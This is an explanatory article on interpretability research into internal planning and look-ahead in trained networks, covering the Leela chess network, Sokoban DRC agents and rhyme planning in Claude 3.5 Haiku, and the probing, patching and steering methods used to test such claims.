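# Internal planning and look-ahead in trained neural networks as a test of interpretability

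## What is internal planning, and why is finding it a test of interpretability?

A trained neural network plans internally when it uses information about a later output or state to choose the present one. That information lies in the network's activations, the numbers it computes between input and output, and may not show in anything the network writes or does. Interpretability researchers, who study these internal computations, have reported planning or something close to it in three very different networks. Jenner, Kapur and colleagues found that the chess network Leela takes later moves into account in some positions (*Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, 2024). Bush, Chung and colleagues found that an agent playing the puzzle game Sokoban forms routes for the boxes it has to push (*Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, 2025).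 Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues found that Anthropic's language model Claude 3.5 Haiku sometimes picks a rhyme before it writes the line (*On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, 2025).

Each of these networks produces one step at a time: a move, an action, or a token (a word or piece of a word). Nobody programmed a planning procedure into them. A network might react to the present input alone, using rules it learned in training, or it might represent where it is going and choose the next step accordingly. Often, the output is consistent with both. After a first line that ends in "grab it", a language model could write sensible English word by word and look for a rhyme only when the line needed one, or it could choose "rabbit" at the start and write towards it. Both processes could produce the same couplet. Sokoban agents like those Bush and colleagues studied perform better with extra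 computing time, which looks like planning, but other mechanisms could produce the same behaviour in that game. Mistakes are ambiguous too, because the look-ahead may have failed, or it may have run normally and been overridden by something else. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) examines chess puzzles that a network gets wrong to determine which of these happened.

### Where a plan could sit

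A forward pass is one run of a network from input to output. Leela and Claude are both transformers, which process input as a sequence of tokens. In Leela, each of the board's 64 squares is treated as a token. The network turns each token into a long list of numbers and revises that list through a stack of layers. Within a layer, the multi-layer perceptron (MLP) processes the information at each token position separately, while attention moves information between positions. Attention is divided among several attention heads, each with its own pattern of which positions pass information to which. Researchers can therefore examine what the network has computed at a particular token and layer, which can differ from what it has computed at the next token or the next layer.

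A language model needs a forward pass for every token it produces. In *PatchLens*, Lincroft, Chan and colleagues (2026) explain for non-experts that each new token is added to the end of the input and the model runs again, using only its fixed weights and the text so far. Attention in such a model also runs one way, so a position can draw on earlier positions but never on later ones. This narrows down where a hidden plan could be stored. If the model chooses a rhyme at the end of the first line, its representation of that rhyme forms at that position. Later text can't alter the representation, so it stays the same on every later run, and later positions can draw on it through attention. Researchers call such a position the planning site.

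The game networks differ here. Leela's attention runs in both directions between squares, and the network chooses a move in a single forward pass, so any look-ahead must happen within that pass. The Sokoban agent is a recurrent network that carries activations from one time step to the next and performs three rounds of computation before each action, so its plan can persist and change while the agent moves.

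### Heuristics, look-ahead and search

A heuristic is a learned rule that maps features of the present input to an output without representing any future step. Jenner and colleagues give the example of the knight fork, an attack by one knight on two pieces at once. Forks are often good moves, and a network could learn to play them purely from their geometry on the board. Later moves did in a sense influence what the network learned, because forks tended to lead to good results in the games behind the training data. But a network using this heuristic represents only the current position when it chooses a move.

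Look-ahead is the stronger claim that the network uses information about future moves or states to choose the present one. Search is a stronger claim still, because the network must also generate several possible continuations, evaluate them and choose among them, so evidence for look-ahead is not enough to show search. Jenner and colleagues followed a single line of play in each position and say that they did not test whether Leela compares different lines. Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, later reported evidence that the network considers several move sequences. That is a step towards showing search, but a network could represent several lines without comparing them.

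Older definitions of planning in reinforcement learning (training by reward) assumed that the agent had an explicit model of its world. Bush and colleagues needed a definition for an agent without one. They define a plan as a sequence of possible future actions, and they say an agent plans if it forms such plans, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and is influenced by them when it acts. Because it requires evaluation, this definition is closer to search than to look-ahead alone. It also makes planning harder to establish, since a network that always followed the first route it represented would not qualify.

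### Forward and backward planning

The most useful definition for language models comes from *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026), which adapted it from the work on Claude. It has two conditions. Given an input of *n* tokens, the model plans forward if it holds a representation of some token or concept *t* that causes it to output *t* at position *n* + *k*, where *k* is greater than 1, so that at least one other token comes in between. It plans backward if the same representation also causes it to produce a context that licenses *t*, meaning words after which *t* fits.

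Their example is the sentence "The capital of Texas is Austin". The model receives "The capital of Texas" and produces "is", then produces "Austin" on the next run. If a representation of Austin is already active at the word "Texas", and removing it stops the model from producing "Austin" two tokens later, the model has planned forward. If the model still produces "is" after the removal, the representation did not influence the choice of "is", so the model has not planned backward. The model probably would still produce "is", because predicting that word doesn't require information about which city is the capital of Texas.

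The prompt "Someone who handles financial records is" continues naturally with "an accountant", where the article depends on the noun that follows it. A model that represents *accountant* early, and outputs "an" because of it, meets both conditions, though only over a distance of two tokens.

The definition deliberately requires more than being able to predict future tokens from a model's activations. Hanna and Ameisen give the example of a model that always outputs 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on. A classifier trained on its activations could probably predict many of its future tokens, yet the task requires no planning.

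Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026), in *What's the Plan?*, use the same pair of terms and add a standard for success: the words in between should make the goal word more likely. Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, turned the idea into a procedure. They look for a component at an early position that promotes a later token, suppress it, and let the model continue. The component counts as planning if three things follow:

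- the next token changes;
- at least one token between it and the future token changes;
- the future token disappears from the output.

This version is easier to apply but looser, because any change in the intermediate words counts. An intervention that only disrupted the sentence could therefore qualify, so Nainani and colleagues exclude cases where the output becomes nonsense. Hanna and Ameisen require the new words to lead to a specific target, which better matches the ordinary meaning of "planning" but is harder to measure. None of the three definitions for language models requires the model to weigh candidate words against each other, so a model can plan in this sense without searching.

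### Probes, patching, ablation and steering

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to recover a given piece of information from activations. In the usual linear form it computes a score for each possible answer *j*,

*l<sub>j</sub>* = *w<sub>j</sub>* · *g*,

where *g* is the list of activations and *w<sub>j</sub>* a list of weights learned for that answer, and the highest score wins. A successful probe tells researchers that the information is present. What else they may conclude is, according to *Probing Classifiers* (2021), "less obvious". A complicated probe may work out the answer for itself, so Bush and colleagues compared their probes with others that received only the raw Sokoban board.

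Even a fair probe doesn't show whether the network uses the information the probe recovers. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) gives an example from image networks that count objects. In the middle layers, changing the tokens that cover the objects flipped the network's answer, but probes recovered little of the count from them. In the final layer, probes recovered the count from those tokens with high accuracy, but changing them no longer affected the answer. So a probe can overstate or understate how much the network's answer depends on particular activations.

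Activation patching directly tests whether a model uses the information in its activations. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) illustrates the method with the prompts "The Louvre is in" and "The Colosseum is in". The researcher runs the model on the Louvre prompt and saves its activations, then runs it on the Colosseum prompt while overwriting some activations with the saved ones. If the output shifts from "Rome" towards "Paris", those activations carried information about the landmark. The choice of prompts determines what the experiment can find. If the Italian "Il Colosseo è dentro" replaced the Louvre prompt, the same procedure would show where the model stores the language of the sentence.

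What a patch tests also depends on its direction. Copying activations from a normal run into a run on an altered input tests whether they are enough to restore the normal behaviour, while copying from the altered run into the normal one tests whether the behaviour needs the original activations. Jenner and colleagues used the second method on chess positions. They changed a small detail of the board, such as a single piece, and copied activations from the changed position into the run on the original one.

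Ablation removes a component's contribution, by setting it to zero or to its average over many inputs, to show what depended on that component. It is less precise, because the activations at "Colosseum" reflect the English language, the landmark and the fact that the sentence states a location, and ablating them can disturb all three at once. If performance drops after an ablation, the component mattered for something, but not necessarily for the plan.

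In steering, researchers shift a model's activations in a chosen direction and observe how its behaviour changes. Maar and colleagues average the activations at the end of many lines that rhyme with "pain", subtract the average for lines that rhyme with "sick", multiply the difference by 1.5, and add it at a single token while the model writes. Hanna and Ameisen use features, which are directions in the activations that tend to represent one recognisable concept, and multiply the strength of a planning feature by five. Maar and colleagues reason that if no representation at one position concerned a later word, changing the activations there would not change the later word in a predictable way. A large enough shift almost anywhere will change the text somehow, so steering supports a claim of planning when the text changes in the particular way that the altered plan implies.

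### Planning as a test

*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) defines understanding a network as the ability to use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behaviour or reach other practical goals. By that standard, a plausible diagram of a network's insides is worth little until it leads to a correct prediction or a successful change. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, records recent calls for interpretability to produce falsifiable, reproducible claims.

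Claims about planning suit this kind of test unusually well because they are specific. The claim that a model represents "rabbit" at the end of the first line, and writes the second line to reach it, specifies a representation, a position and an effect, whereas few experiments could count against the claim that some feature "relates to poetry". Planning claims can also be false, even for a model that rhymes. When Nainani and colleagues gave the small open model Gemma-2-2B the couplet that Claude had completed, the model found a rhyme but failed their test for planning. A planning claim also implies what an intervention should do. *Planning or Improvisation?* (Jacopin, 2026) describes the Claude result as a falsifiable prediction about a single point, because steering at the line break before the second line should redirect the rhyme, and steering anywhere else in the prompt should not.

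Such results can represent three kinds of achievement, which do not support interpretability equally well. One is confirming an expectation. Bush and colleagues first proposed which concepts a planning Sokoban agent would need, such as the direction in which it will next push a box off a given square, and then looked for them in the activations. They might not have found them, so their success gives interpretability some support. But this method can find only the concepts that researchers think to propose.

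A result that contradicts researchers' expectations is better evidence that their tools are not just reflecting their assumptions. Lindsey and colleagues "initially hypothesized" that Claude improvised its rhymes, but their analysis suggested that it planned them. A surprising result can still be an artefact of the method, though. Their analysis used a more interpretable imitation of Claude, so they treat its findings as hypotheses until interventions on the real model support them.

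Predicting the result of a new experiment is the most demanding achievement, because a mistaken account of the mechanism can easily fail. Jenner and colleagues reasoned that if Leela represents future moves on the squares where the pieces will land, then disturbing those squares should damage its choice of move more than disturbing others, and they measured the effect. A prediction that holds in one network may still fail in another. Jacopin looked for the planning site at the line break in four small open models and did not find it. He interprets this as a limit on where the Claude result applies, not as a refutation.

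## What did the behaviour of game agents suggest before anyone looked inside?

Years before researchers found plans in the activations of game-playing networks, they suspected that some of these networks were planning. Agents trained on the puzzle game Sokoban solved levels that seemed to require foresight, and they solved more when they had extra computing time before their first move. Chess networks played well even without the search program normally used with them.

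### Sokoban and the levels used to study it

In Sokoban, the player walks around a walled grid and pushes boxes onto target squares. The player can't pull, so a box pushed into a corner stays there, and a single bad push can make a level unsolvable. Even pushing a box onto a target can be a mistake if another box needed that target or can no longer get past. Researchers use the game to study planning because a player who considers only the next push will often get stuck. Bush and colleagues note that Sokoban is PSPACE-complete, which puts it among the hardest problems that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory.

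In *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning* (2019), Guez, Mirza and colleagues trained the first of the Sokoban agents that interpretability researchers later studied. A program generated the levels, each with four boxes on a 10 × 10 grid whose outer squares are walls. The agent trained on 900,000 levels and was tested on different ones, so it could not succeed by memorising solutions. The researchers also made a medium-difficulty set by keeping only levels that a weaker agent had failed ten times, and a hard set in the same way using a stronger agent.

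### The DRC agent

Earlier researchers had often built a planning procedure into the network, for example by arranging its parts like a search tree. Guez and colleagues used standard components instead, to see whether planning would develop without that help. Their basic component was the ConvLSTM, a recurrent layer whose memory is laid out as a grid. It updates each square based on that square and its neighbours, using the same learned weights everywhere.

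A Deep Repeated ConvLSTM, or DRC, stacks *D* of these layers and runs the whole stack *N* times before each action. Each run is called a tick. The version that worked best overall, DRC(3,3), has three layers and three ticks. If *i<sub>t</sub>* is the encoded board at step *t* and *s*<sub>*t*−1</sub> is the memory left over from the previous step, the new memory is

*s<sub>t</sub>* = *f*(*f*(*f*(*s*<sub>*t*−1</sub>, *i<sub>t</sub>*), *i<sub>t</sub>*), *i<sub>t</sub>*),

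where *f* is one run through the three layers. Because every tick uses the same weights, the network can repeat a procedure and improve its result each time.

The agent learned without a model of the game, meaning nobody gave it the rules or trained it to predict the next board. It received 10 points for completing a level and 1 for putting a box on a target, and it lost 1 for taking a box off a target and a small amount for every step. The network outputs a probability for each action and an estimate, *v*, of the reward still to come. After an action, the training algorithm compares *v* with the return *g* the agent went on to receive. If *g* is higher, the algorithm makes that action more likely in similar situations, and if *g* is lower, less likely. This procedure does not directly reward the network for representing a route.

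### Behavioural signs of planning

Guez and colleagues took what they called a "behaviourist approach". They argued that an agent with a planning algorithm should cope with new situations, learn from relatively little data and make good use of extra thinking time, and they tested for each of these abilities.

After a billion training steps, DRC(3,3) solved 99% of the unseen levels in the ordinary test set. Three networks with built-in planning structures solved only 84%, 57% and 56%. DRC(3,3) also performed well on levels with more boxes than those in its training set. When the researchers raised the number of boxes from four to seven, its success rate fell by only 3.5 percentage points, compared with 18.5 for the smaller DRC(1,1).

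To test data efficiency, the researchers trained both versions on just 10,000 levels. DRC(3,3) did 6.5 points worse on new levels than on its training levels, whereas DRC(1,1) did 33.5 points worse. They found this surprising because one would expect the larger network, DRC(3,3), to memorise a small set of levels more easily and therefore generalise worse.

To test whether extra thinking time helped, researchers made trained agents do nothing for up to ten steps at the start of a level, so the network kept computing while the board stayed the same. DRC agents, which have a grid-shaped memory, then solved about 5% more of the medium levels. A simpler recurrent network without that memory did not improve.

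### What the agent does with extra time

Garriga-Alonso, Taufeeque and Gleave (2024), in *Planning behavior in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, trained their own DRC(3,3) and found a similar effect. Six extra thinking steps raised its success rate on 50,000 medium levels from 76.6% to 81.3%, and more steps did not raise it further. Of all the levels, 6.9% went from failed to solved and 2.2% went from solved to failed.

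The extra steps seem to help mainly by preventing hasty pushes. In the levels the agent solved only with extra time, it took longer to place the first three boxes but placed the fourth one sooner. In one example, the agent without extra time began by pushing a box one square to the right and soon could no longer get another box to its target. With six thinking steps, it started with a different box and solved the level.

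Levels that needed more thinking steps also tended to have longer solutions. Garriga-Alonso and colleagues found the shortest solutions with A*, a standard search algorithm, and recorded how many positions it examined for each level. That number was only weakly related to the number of thinking steps the network needed. The researchers suggest that the network uses different heuristics from the ones they gave A*. This makes it hard to use the benefit of extra thinking time to infer what kind of procedure the network runs.

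They also noticed that the agent sometimes walked in a circle without touching a box. The agent lost 0.1 points for every step, so training should have discouraged this. They thought the agent was pacing to gain computing time. A four-step loop gives the network twelve more ticks and leaves the boxes where they were.

The researchers tested this in several ways, some of them in a later version of the paper. Most loops began within the first five steps of a level, when a mistake can do the most damage, and making the agent think for six steps before it moved eliminated about 75% of these early loops. In another test, the researchers made the agent stand still just as it was about to walk in a loop, for as many steps as the loop would have taken. In at least 60% of levels, the agent then made exactly the same moves as it had made after the loop when left alone, for at least 30 steps, which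 is the median length of a solution in the training set.

In another experiment, they retrained the agent with an option to stand still and varied the penalty for using it. When standing still carried a smaller penalty than moving, the agent did it more often, and the total number of steps it spent standing still or looping stayed roughly constant. Finally, they used probes to read the agent's future box pushes from its activations. These readings were less accurate at the start of a loop than at comparable moments elsewhere, but they improved faster during the loop, by 0.96 points per step compared with 0.60. However, the two distributions overlapped, and the researchers accept that some loops are probably accidental.

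These experiments give good evidence that loops provide useful computing time, since standing still works about as well. The evidence that the agent loops deliberately is weaker. Training could have reinforced looping on certain kinds of board because it led to higher rewards there, without the network representing that it needed more time. A probe trained to detect whether the agent was in a loop did only modestly better than always predicting yes, which the researchers take as a sign that the network doesn't represent whether it is looping. The agent also walks in circles until time runs out after a level becomes unsolvable, when more computation can't help.

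### Chess without a search program

In chess, the comparable evidence was playing strength. Engines such as Leela and DeepMind's AlphaZero combine a neural network with a search program that explores possible continuations. The network has a policy output, which gives a probability for each move, and a value output, which estimates who will win. Researchers can switch off the search program and play the move with the highest probability, which takes one forward pass. They can also use the value output alone, by trying every legal move and choosing the one that leads to the position with the best estimate. This second method is usually stronger, but it adds one move of look-ahead from outside the network.

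In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) trained a transformer with 270 million parameters to imitate the judgements of Stockfish, a leading search-based chess engine. Stockfish evaluated every legal move in the positions from 10 million human games, which produced about 15 billion training examples. The transformer estimates the value of each legal move separately, and the program plays the move with the highest estimate. The researchers compared it with other systems in a tournament and on 10,000 puzzles.

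| System | How it chose moves | Tournament Elo | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero | policy alone | 1777 | 56.1% |
| AlphaZero | value alone | 1992 | 82.0% |
| AlphaZero | with search | 2470 | 95.6% |
| Leela | policy alone | 2292 | 88.6% |
| Leela | value alone | 2418 | 95.9% |
| Leela | with search | 2858 | 99.6% |
| Transformer of Ruoss and colleagues | estimated value of each move | 2299 | 95.4% |
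| Stockfish 16 | with search, 50 ms per move | 2711 | 99.8% |

Leela's policy was rated 566 Elo points below Leela with search. Under the standard Elo formula, it should therefore score only about 4% of the available points against Leela with search. The policy still solved almost nine in ten puzzles, and a puzzle counted as solved only if every move was correct.

These scores are from early 2024, and the Leela network in the comparison was an older convolutional one. Leela Chess Zero's *How well do Lc0 networks compare to the greatest transformer network* (2024) reported that the policy of a newer Leela transformer solved more hard puzzles than Ruoss and colleagues' transformer, though the two tests were not strictly comparable. By August 2026, Leela's released transformer was the strongest chess network that played without search, according to *Beyond Search-Imitation* (Miłosz, Duch and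 Grabowski, 2026). The strongest engines still used search. *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* (2026) puts Stockfish at 3652 and Leela at 3444 in April 2026, on a rating list separate from the 2024 tournament.

Ruoss and colleagues said their transformer played at grandmaster level because it was rated 2895 in fast online games against humans. Miłosz and colleagues think this label goes beyond the evidence. The same transformer was rated only 2299 against other engines, online ratings are well above over-the-board ratings, and nobody had tested such networks in long games. They also found that training Leela's network further on puzzles alone produced the largest tactical gains in their study but lowered its playing strength by roughly 260 Elo points.

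Networks that play without search have still been trained on the results of search. Ruoss and colleagues trained on values produced by Stockfish's search, and Leela's released transformer was trained to match how often a search program had visited each move. Their strength could therefore come from heuristics that summarise the results of many past searches.

### Could heuristics explain these signs?

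Ruoss and colleagues argue that memorisation can't explain their results, because almost every game soon reaches positions that were not in the training data. Only 1.33% of their puzzle positions were in that data. This is convincing evidence against memorisation, but a heuristic, such as the one for knight forks, also works on new positions.

The same is true of Sokoban. In experiments by Guez and colleagues, a plain convolutional network with no memory solved 92% of unseen levels, and a ResNet, a deeper network of a similar kind, solved 96%. Garriga-Alonso and colleagues found that the DRC did better than the ResNet on hard levels, but only by as much as its better results on ordinary levels would predict. The plain network and the ResNet might each plan within a single forward pass, so these scores don't rule out planning, but they don't show that it is needed. The results with seven boxes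 might not require planning either, because a rule that handles each box according to its surroundings could work for seven boxes as well as for four.

The benefit of extra thinking time is the hardest sign to explain with heuristics. A rule that maps the board directly to an action would give the same answer however long the board stayed unchanged, so the network must be doing something that takes several steps, though it could be something other than planning. In a DRC, each layer passes detailed information only between neighbouring squares, although the network also receives a rough summary of the whole board. More ticks would let information about distant walls and boxes spread further, which might help the network work out which squares it can reach now and choose better moves without representing any future action. Pacing is also inconclusive, because it shows that extra computation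 is useful but not what the network computes.

Researchers drew different conclusions from this evidence. Guez and colleagues thought their networks had learned "an algorithm for approximate planning" and computed a plan over many steps. *Pacing Outside the Box*, a post about the replication, called the gain from thinking time "highly suggestive of planning" and described the agent as a mesa-optimizer, a trained network that itself searches for ways to reach a goal. Bush and colleagues treated it as an open question whether the behaviour came from planning or from "complex learned heuristics".

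If the Sokoban agent was planning, its activations should contain information about moves it would make much later, and that information should become more accurate with each tick. Changing that information should also change the agent's route. If the agent relied only on heuristics, its activations might describe the present board in detail, but there would be no reason to expect them to contain a route the agent had not yet begun to follow. Researchers later tested these predictions with probes and interventions.

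In chess, behaviour gave less guidance about what to look for inside the network. Leela's network chooses a move in one forward pass, so researchers couldn't give it extra time and see whether it improved. Guez and colleagues had raised the underlying problem in 2019 by asking how to describe a network that had learned to imitate a planner almost perfectly. Such a network counts as planning by their behavioural standard, whether or not it represents future moves.

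## Does the Sokoban agent hold a plan that guides its moves?

Bush and colleagues tested whether a Sokoban agent forms plans, evaluates them and acts on them, as their definition of planning requires. They used probes to find out whether the network's activations represent its future moves, tracked how those representations develop from tick to tick, and then altered them to see whether the agent would take a different route.

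The researchers trained their own DRC(3,3), which has three layers and runs three ticks per action, and it solved 97.3% of unseen levels. The board is 8 × 8 without the outer walls, and the network receives each square as a symbol for one of seven states, such as a wall, a box or an empty target. In every layer, the network's memory has the same 8 × 8 layout and holds 32 numbers for each square. Researchers can therefore test what information the 32 numbers at one position contain about the matching square of the board.

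### What the probes looked for

Before training a probe, the researchers had to guess what form a plan would take. What happens on a Sokoban square depends on the squares next to it, so they expected the agent to plan in terms of single squares rather than whole boards. They proposed two concepts:

- *agent approach direction*: the direction from which the agent will next step onto the square;
- *box push direction*: the direction in which the agent will next push a box off the square.

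Each concept has five possible values: up, down, left, right and "never", which means the event will not happen again before the level ends.

Neither value is visible on the board. The researchers could label a square only after the agent had finished the level, by recording what it had done there. The labels also change as the agent moves, because once it has stepped onto a square, the label refers to its next visit. A probe that gets the labels right is therefore predicting what this agent will do, including its mistakes.

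The smaller of the two main probes reads the 32 numbers at one square after the last tick of a step. It is linear and has only 160 weights, 32 for each answer. The larger probe also reads the eight surrounding squares. The researchers trained separate probes for each layer on 3,000 episodes of play and tested them on another 1,000.

The right answer for most squares is "never", so a probe could be highly accurate without learning anything about routes. The researchers therefore used the F1 score,

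*F*<sub>1</sub> = 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*),

where *P* (precision) is the share of the probe's "left" answers, for example, that are correct, and *R* (recall) is the share of the true "left" squares that it finds. Macro F1 is the average over the five answers. A probe that always answered "never" would score below 0.2.

| Concept | Squares the probe reads | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
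| Agent approach direction | 1 | 0.80 | 0.86 | 0.85 | 0.23 |
| Agent approach direction | 9 | 0.88 | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.46 |
| Box push direction | 1 | 0.87 | 0.93 | 0.87 | 0.25 |
| Box push direction | 9 | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.52 |

The baseline probes read the board instead of the activations. A baseline probe given only one square could do little except predict "never", so the nine-square baseline is the fairer comparison. It scored about 0.5, far below even the probes that read activations at a single square. The activations must therefore contain information about the future that a linear probe could not extract from the nearby squares. The comparison does not show how the network obtained this information, because even a large linear baseline can't compute a route around walls.

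Reading nine squares instead of one roughly doubled the baseline's score but added much less to the scores of probes that read activations. Bush and colleagues concluded that the network stores most of what it represents about a square at the matching position in its memory. This allowed them to try editing the plan one square at a time in later experiments.

### How a route forms

When Bush and colleagues applied a probe to every square and drew its outputs as arrows, the arrows tended to form continuous routes from particular boxes to particular targets. Early in a level, the arrows often already showed a full solution. They also contained mistakes, such as a missing arrow in the middle of a route. The agent's walking path had more mistakes than the box routes, and most mistakes disappeared within a few steps. The researchers suspect that the network mainly computes where the boxes should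 go and then fills in the agent's path.

In one of their hand-built levels, the route changed within the agent's first two steps, or six ticks. After the first tick, the arrows led from the upper-left box down into a corridor and along it to the central target. This was the shortest route, but it could not work. To push the box right along the corridor, the agent would have to stand to its left, and the box itself would block the way there. The box would also cut the agent off from another box and target in the lower left. Over the following ticks, arrows along a longer route that avoided the corridor replaced the ones through it.

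In another level, the arrows at first led two boxes to the same target. One box could not reach any other target, and by the fifth tick the other box's route led elsewhere. The researchers take this as a sign that the network represents a consequence of its plan, namely that a box on a target leaves no room for another.

Some routes grew from a box towards a target, while others grew from a target back towards a box, and the two could meet in between. Several routes could also grow during the same tick. Bush and colleagues therefore compare the process to parallel bidirectional search. Searching from both ends can save a lot of work because each half covers only part of the distance. Ordinary search programs extend one position at a time, but a convolutional network applies the same operation to every square at once, so it can extend many routes together. Sokoban also suits this method unusually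 well because the boxes and targets are obvious places to start.

The researchers chose these examples from levels they had designed to make the routes easy to see. Their broader evidence comes from 1,000 episodes in which they made the agent stand still for its first five steps, which gave it 15 ticks before it could move. Over those ticks, the decoded plan predicted the agent's later behaviour more and more accurately, which fits the earlier finding that agents solve more levels after extra thinking time.

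Extra ticks might still help only by spreading information about distant parts of the board. In one set of levels relevant to this possibility, a box stands next to a target at the entrance to a corridor, and another box and target lie at the far end. Pushing the first box onto the nearby target brings an immediate reward but seals the corridor, so the agent has to push that box out of the way instead. The researchers made 80 levels for each of several corridor lengths. The agent solved at least half of the length-2 levels without any thinking steps, but it needed two thinking steps to do so at length 10 and three at length 14.

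In the examples examined at length 14, the decoded walking path at first led straight to the bad push. During the thinking steps, a path grew backwards from the far end of the corridor. When it reached the entrance, the arrows changed so that the agent would push the first box aside. The information spreading across the board in these levels included the agent's own future path.

The researchers also tested the network on boards unlike those in training. Routes formed on boards with five or six boxes, and even on boards without the agent, though in some of these the routes later vanished for reasons the researchers could not explain. When they added a wall across a planned route partway through a level, a new route formed around it. When they removed a wall to open a shortcut, the decoded route switched to the shortcut in three of the five examples they show and stayed the same in the other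 two. Bush and colleagues suggest that the network treats some routes as complete and stops working on them. If so, it repairs broken plans more reliably than it improves working ones, which falls short of a search that keeps comparing alternatives.

### Making the agent take the long way round

The decoded routes might still have been a by-product that played no part in choosing moves. To test this, the researchers used the probes' own weights to edit the network's memory. Adding *w<sub>k</sub>*, the weights for answer *k*, to the activations at a square makes the probe more likely to give that answer there:

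*g′<sub>x,y</sub>* = *g<sub>x,y</sub>* + *αw<sub>k</sub>*.

Here *g<sub>x,y</sub>* is the list of 32 numbers at the square in column *x* and row *y*, and *α* is the strength of the change, which was 1 in the main experiment.

The researchers built two kinds of level in which the agent normally takes the shorter of two routes. In one kind, the agent must take either a short or a long path to the part of the board that holds all the boxes and targets. In the other, three boxes are already next to targets, and the agent can push the fourth along a short or a long route. Each kind had 200 levels, made by rotating and reflecting 25 designs.

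The researchers intervened by adding the weights for "never" on every square of the short route at every step. On the first square of the long route, they added the weights for the direction that led along it, until the agent moved onto that square or pushed the box off it. An attempt counted as a success only if the agent solved the level by the long route, so an intervention that merely confused the agent would usually fail. As a control, the researchers repeated the procedure with random weights from untrained probes, scaled to a similar size. The table gives success rates averaged over five probes.

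| What had to take the long route | Layer | Trained probe | Random probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent | 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% |
| Agent | 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% |
| Agent | 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% |
| Box | 1 | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| Box | 2 | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| Box | 3 | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The random directions worked surprisingly often, perhaps because the agent had only two routes and almost any disturbance on the short one could send it the other way. Their success rates also varied widely, with a standard deviation of up to 38 percentage points across the five random probes. The trained directions were much more reliable in the walking levels and in the deeper layers of the pushing levels. The result for boxes in layer 1 is the least convincing.

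The researchers wrote a direction onto only one square of the long route. In the examples they show, the network filled in the directions for many squares they had not edited, and four steps later the decoded plan followed the long route. This result is more informative than the success rates alone, and it is hard to explain if each square's direction is a separate reaction to its surroundings.

As expected, the intervention changed little when its strength, *α*, was too low, and success fell when *α* was too high, probably because the activations no longer resembled any the network normally produced. Writing directions onto more squares of the long route raised success at low strengths and lowered it at high ones. When the researchers left out the "never" part, success fell in both kinds of level, but much more in the walking levels. So the agent's choice of path seems to depend heavily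 on which squares the network marks as ones to avoid, and much of the success in the walking levels came from blocking the short path.

The researchers also tried to improve the agent's play, and the result is harder to attribute to blocking. They built 200 more levels with a corridor that the agent could seal by mistake. The agent solved none of them unaided, though it solved most when it had time to think. One intervention wrote a single arrow onto the target at the corridor entrance, representing the step into the corridor that the agent would need to take later. At layer 2, this arrow often led the agent to push the first box aside and solve the level. The representation of a later step had changed an earlier step, as look-ahead requires.

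Writing the correct push onto the box itself worked no better than random directions at layer 2, but at layer 3 it worked much better than writing the arrow in the corridor. Bush and colleagues infer that the network detects conflicts between planned moves at layer 2 or between layers 2 and 3, and that it updates the box routes in layer 3. This is a reasonable guess, but the only evidence for it is a pattern of success rates.

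### When the plans appear in training

Bush and colleagues saved a copy of the agent after every million steps for the first 50 million of its 250 million training steps. For each copy, they trained new probes and counted how many more of 1,000 medium-difficulty levels the agent solved when it had five thinking steps. This gain rose with the probes' accuracy. It was small in copies whose activations contained little information about future moves, and it became reliable only once the probes could read those moves well. The copies that gained from thinking time were also the ones whose decoded plans became more accurate during the thinking steps.

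This timing is weaker evidence than an intervention, because a network improves at many things early in training and any two of them may improve at the same time. But if the agent had benefited from thinking time long before its activations contained a plan, the plan could not have been the reason.

### Other networks and another game

*Interpreting planning in model-free RL*, one researcher's summary of the work, acknowledges that the DRC's grid-shaped memory and repeated ticks suit Sokoban particularly well. Bush and colleagues therefore ran shorter versions of their tests on other networks.

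Two more DRC agents were trained for 100 million steps each. One had a single layer and nine ticks per step. It solved 84.9% of unseen levels, and extra thinking time added only 0.8% on medium levels, but probes could read both concepts from its memory, and the interventions worked. The other had nine layers and a single tick, which makes it close to an ordinary recurrent network. It solved 94.2% of unseen levels and gained 5.3% from extra thinking time on medium levels. Probes could clearly read its box routes only in layers 6 to 8 and its walking paths only in layers 8 and 9. Changing the box routes worked much better at layer 6 than at layer 8, although the probes were slightly more accurate at layer 8. The later layers may hold a copy of the plan that no longer has much influence.

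The researchers also tested a 24-block ResNet with no memory, so any planning had to happen within one forward pass. Probes for box routes became more accurate up to about the tenth block, and probes for the agent's path up to about the sixteenth, then both declined. This suggests that the network plans the box routes before the agent's path. In two of the four levels that the researchers examined in detail, the box routes formed a successful plan by the tenth block. The interventions worked very well at the first block, even though the probes were more accurate later. The researchers suggest that the network forms a rough plan there and then refines it, which would make the early plan easy to change. These results are preliminary, but they help explain how a network without memory could solve nearly as many ordinary Sokoban levels as the DRC.

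In Mini PacMan, the agent eats food in a maze while avoiding ghosts, which it can eat for a short time after taking a pill. The researchers trained a DRC(3,3) on this game and first looked for agent approach direction, but found little sign of it. After some experimenting, they found that probes could predict which squares the agent would visit in the next 16 steps. The decoded paths often led to a pill or an edible ghost, and they changed more than the Sokoban routes did. In a conference talk, Bush and colleagues described this as forward planning over a varying distance. They did not test the paths with interventions, and they think the concepts they probed for only correlate with the ones the network uses. *Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis* also reports planning-like behaviour in recurrent agents trained without a model, in a larger environment where they search for food and avoid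 predators.

### Did the researchers find only what they looked for?

Bush and colleagues chose the concepts, trained probes to find them and called the result a plan. The main doubt about this method, which the Mini PacMan result illustrates, is that a flexible enough search for planning might find something that looks like a plan in almost any capable agent, because an agent's activations have to contain some information about what it will do.

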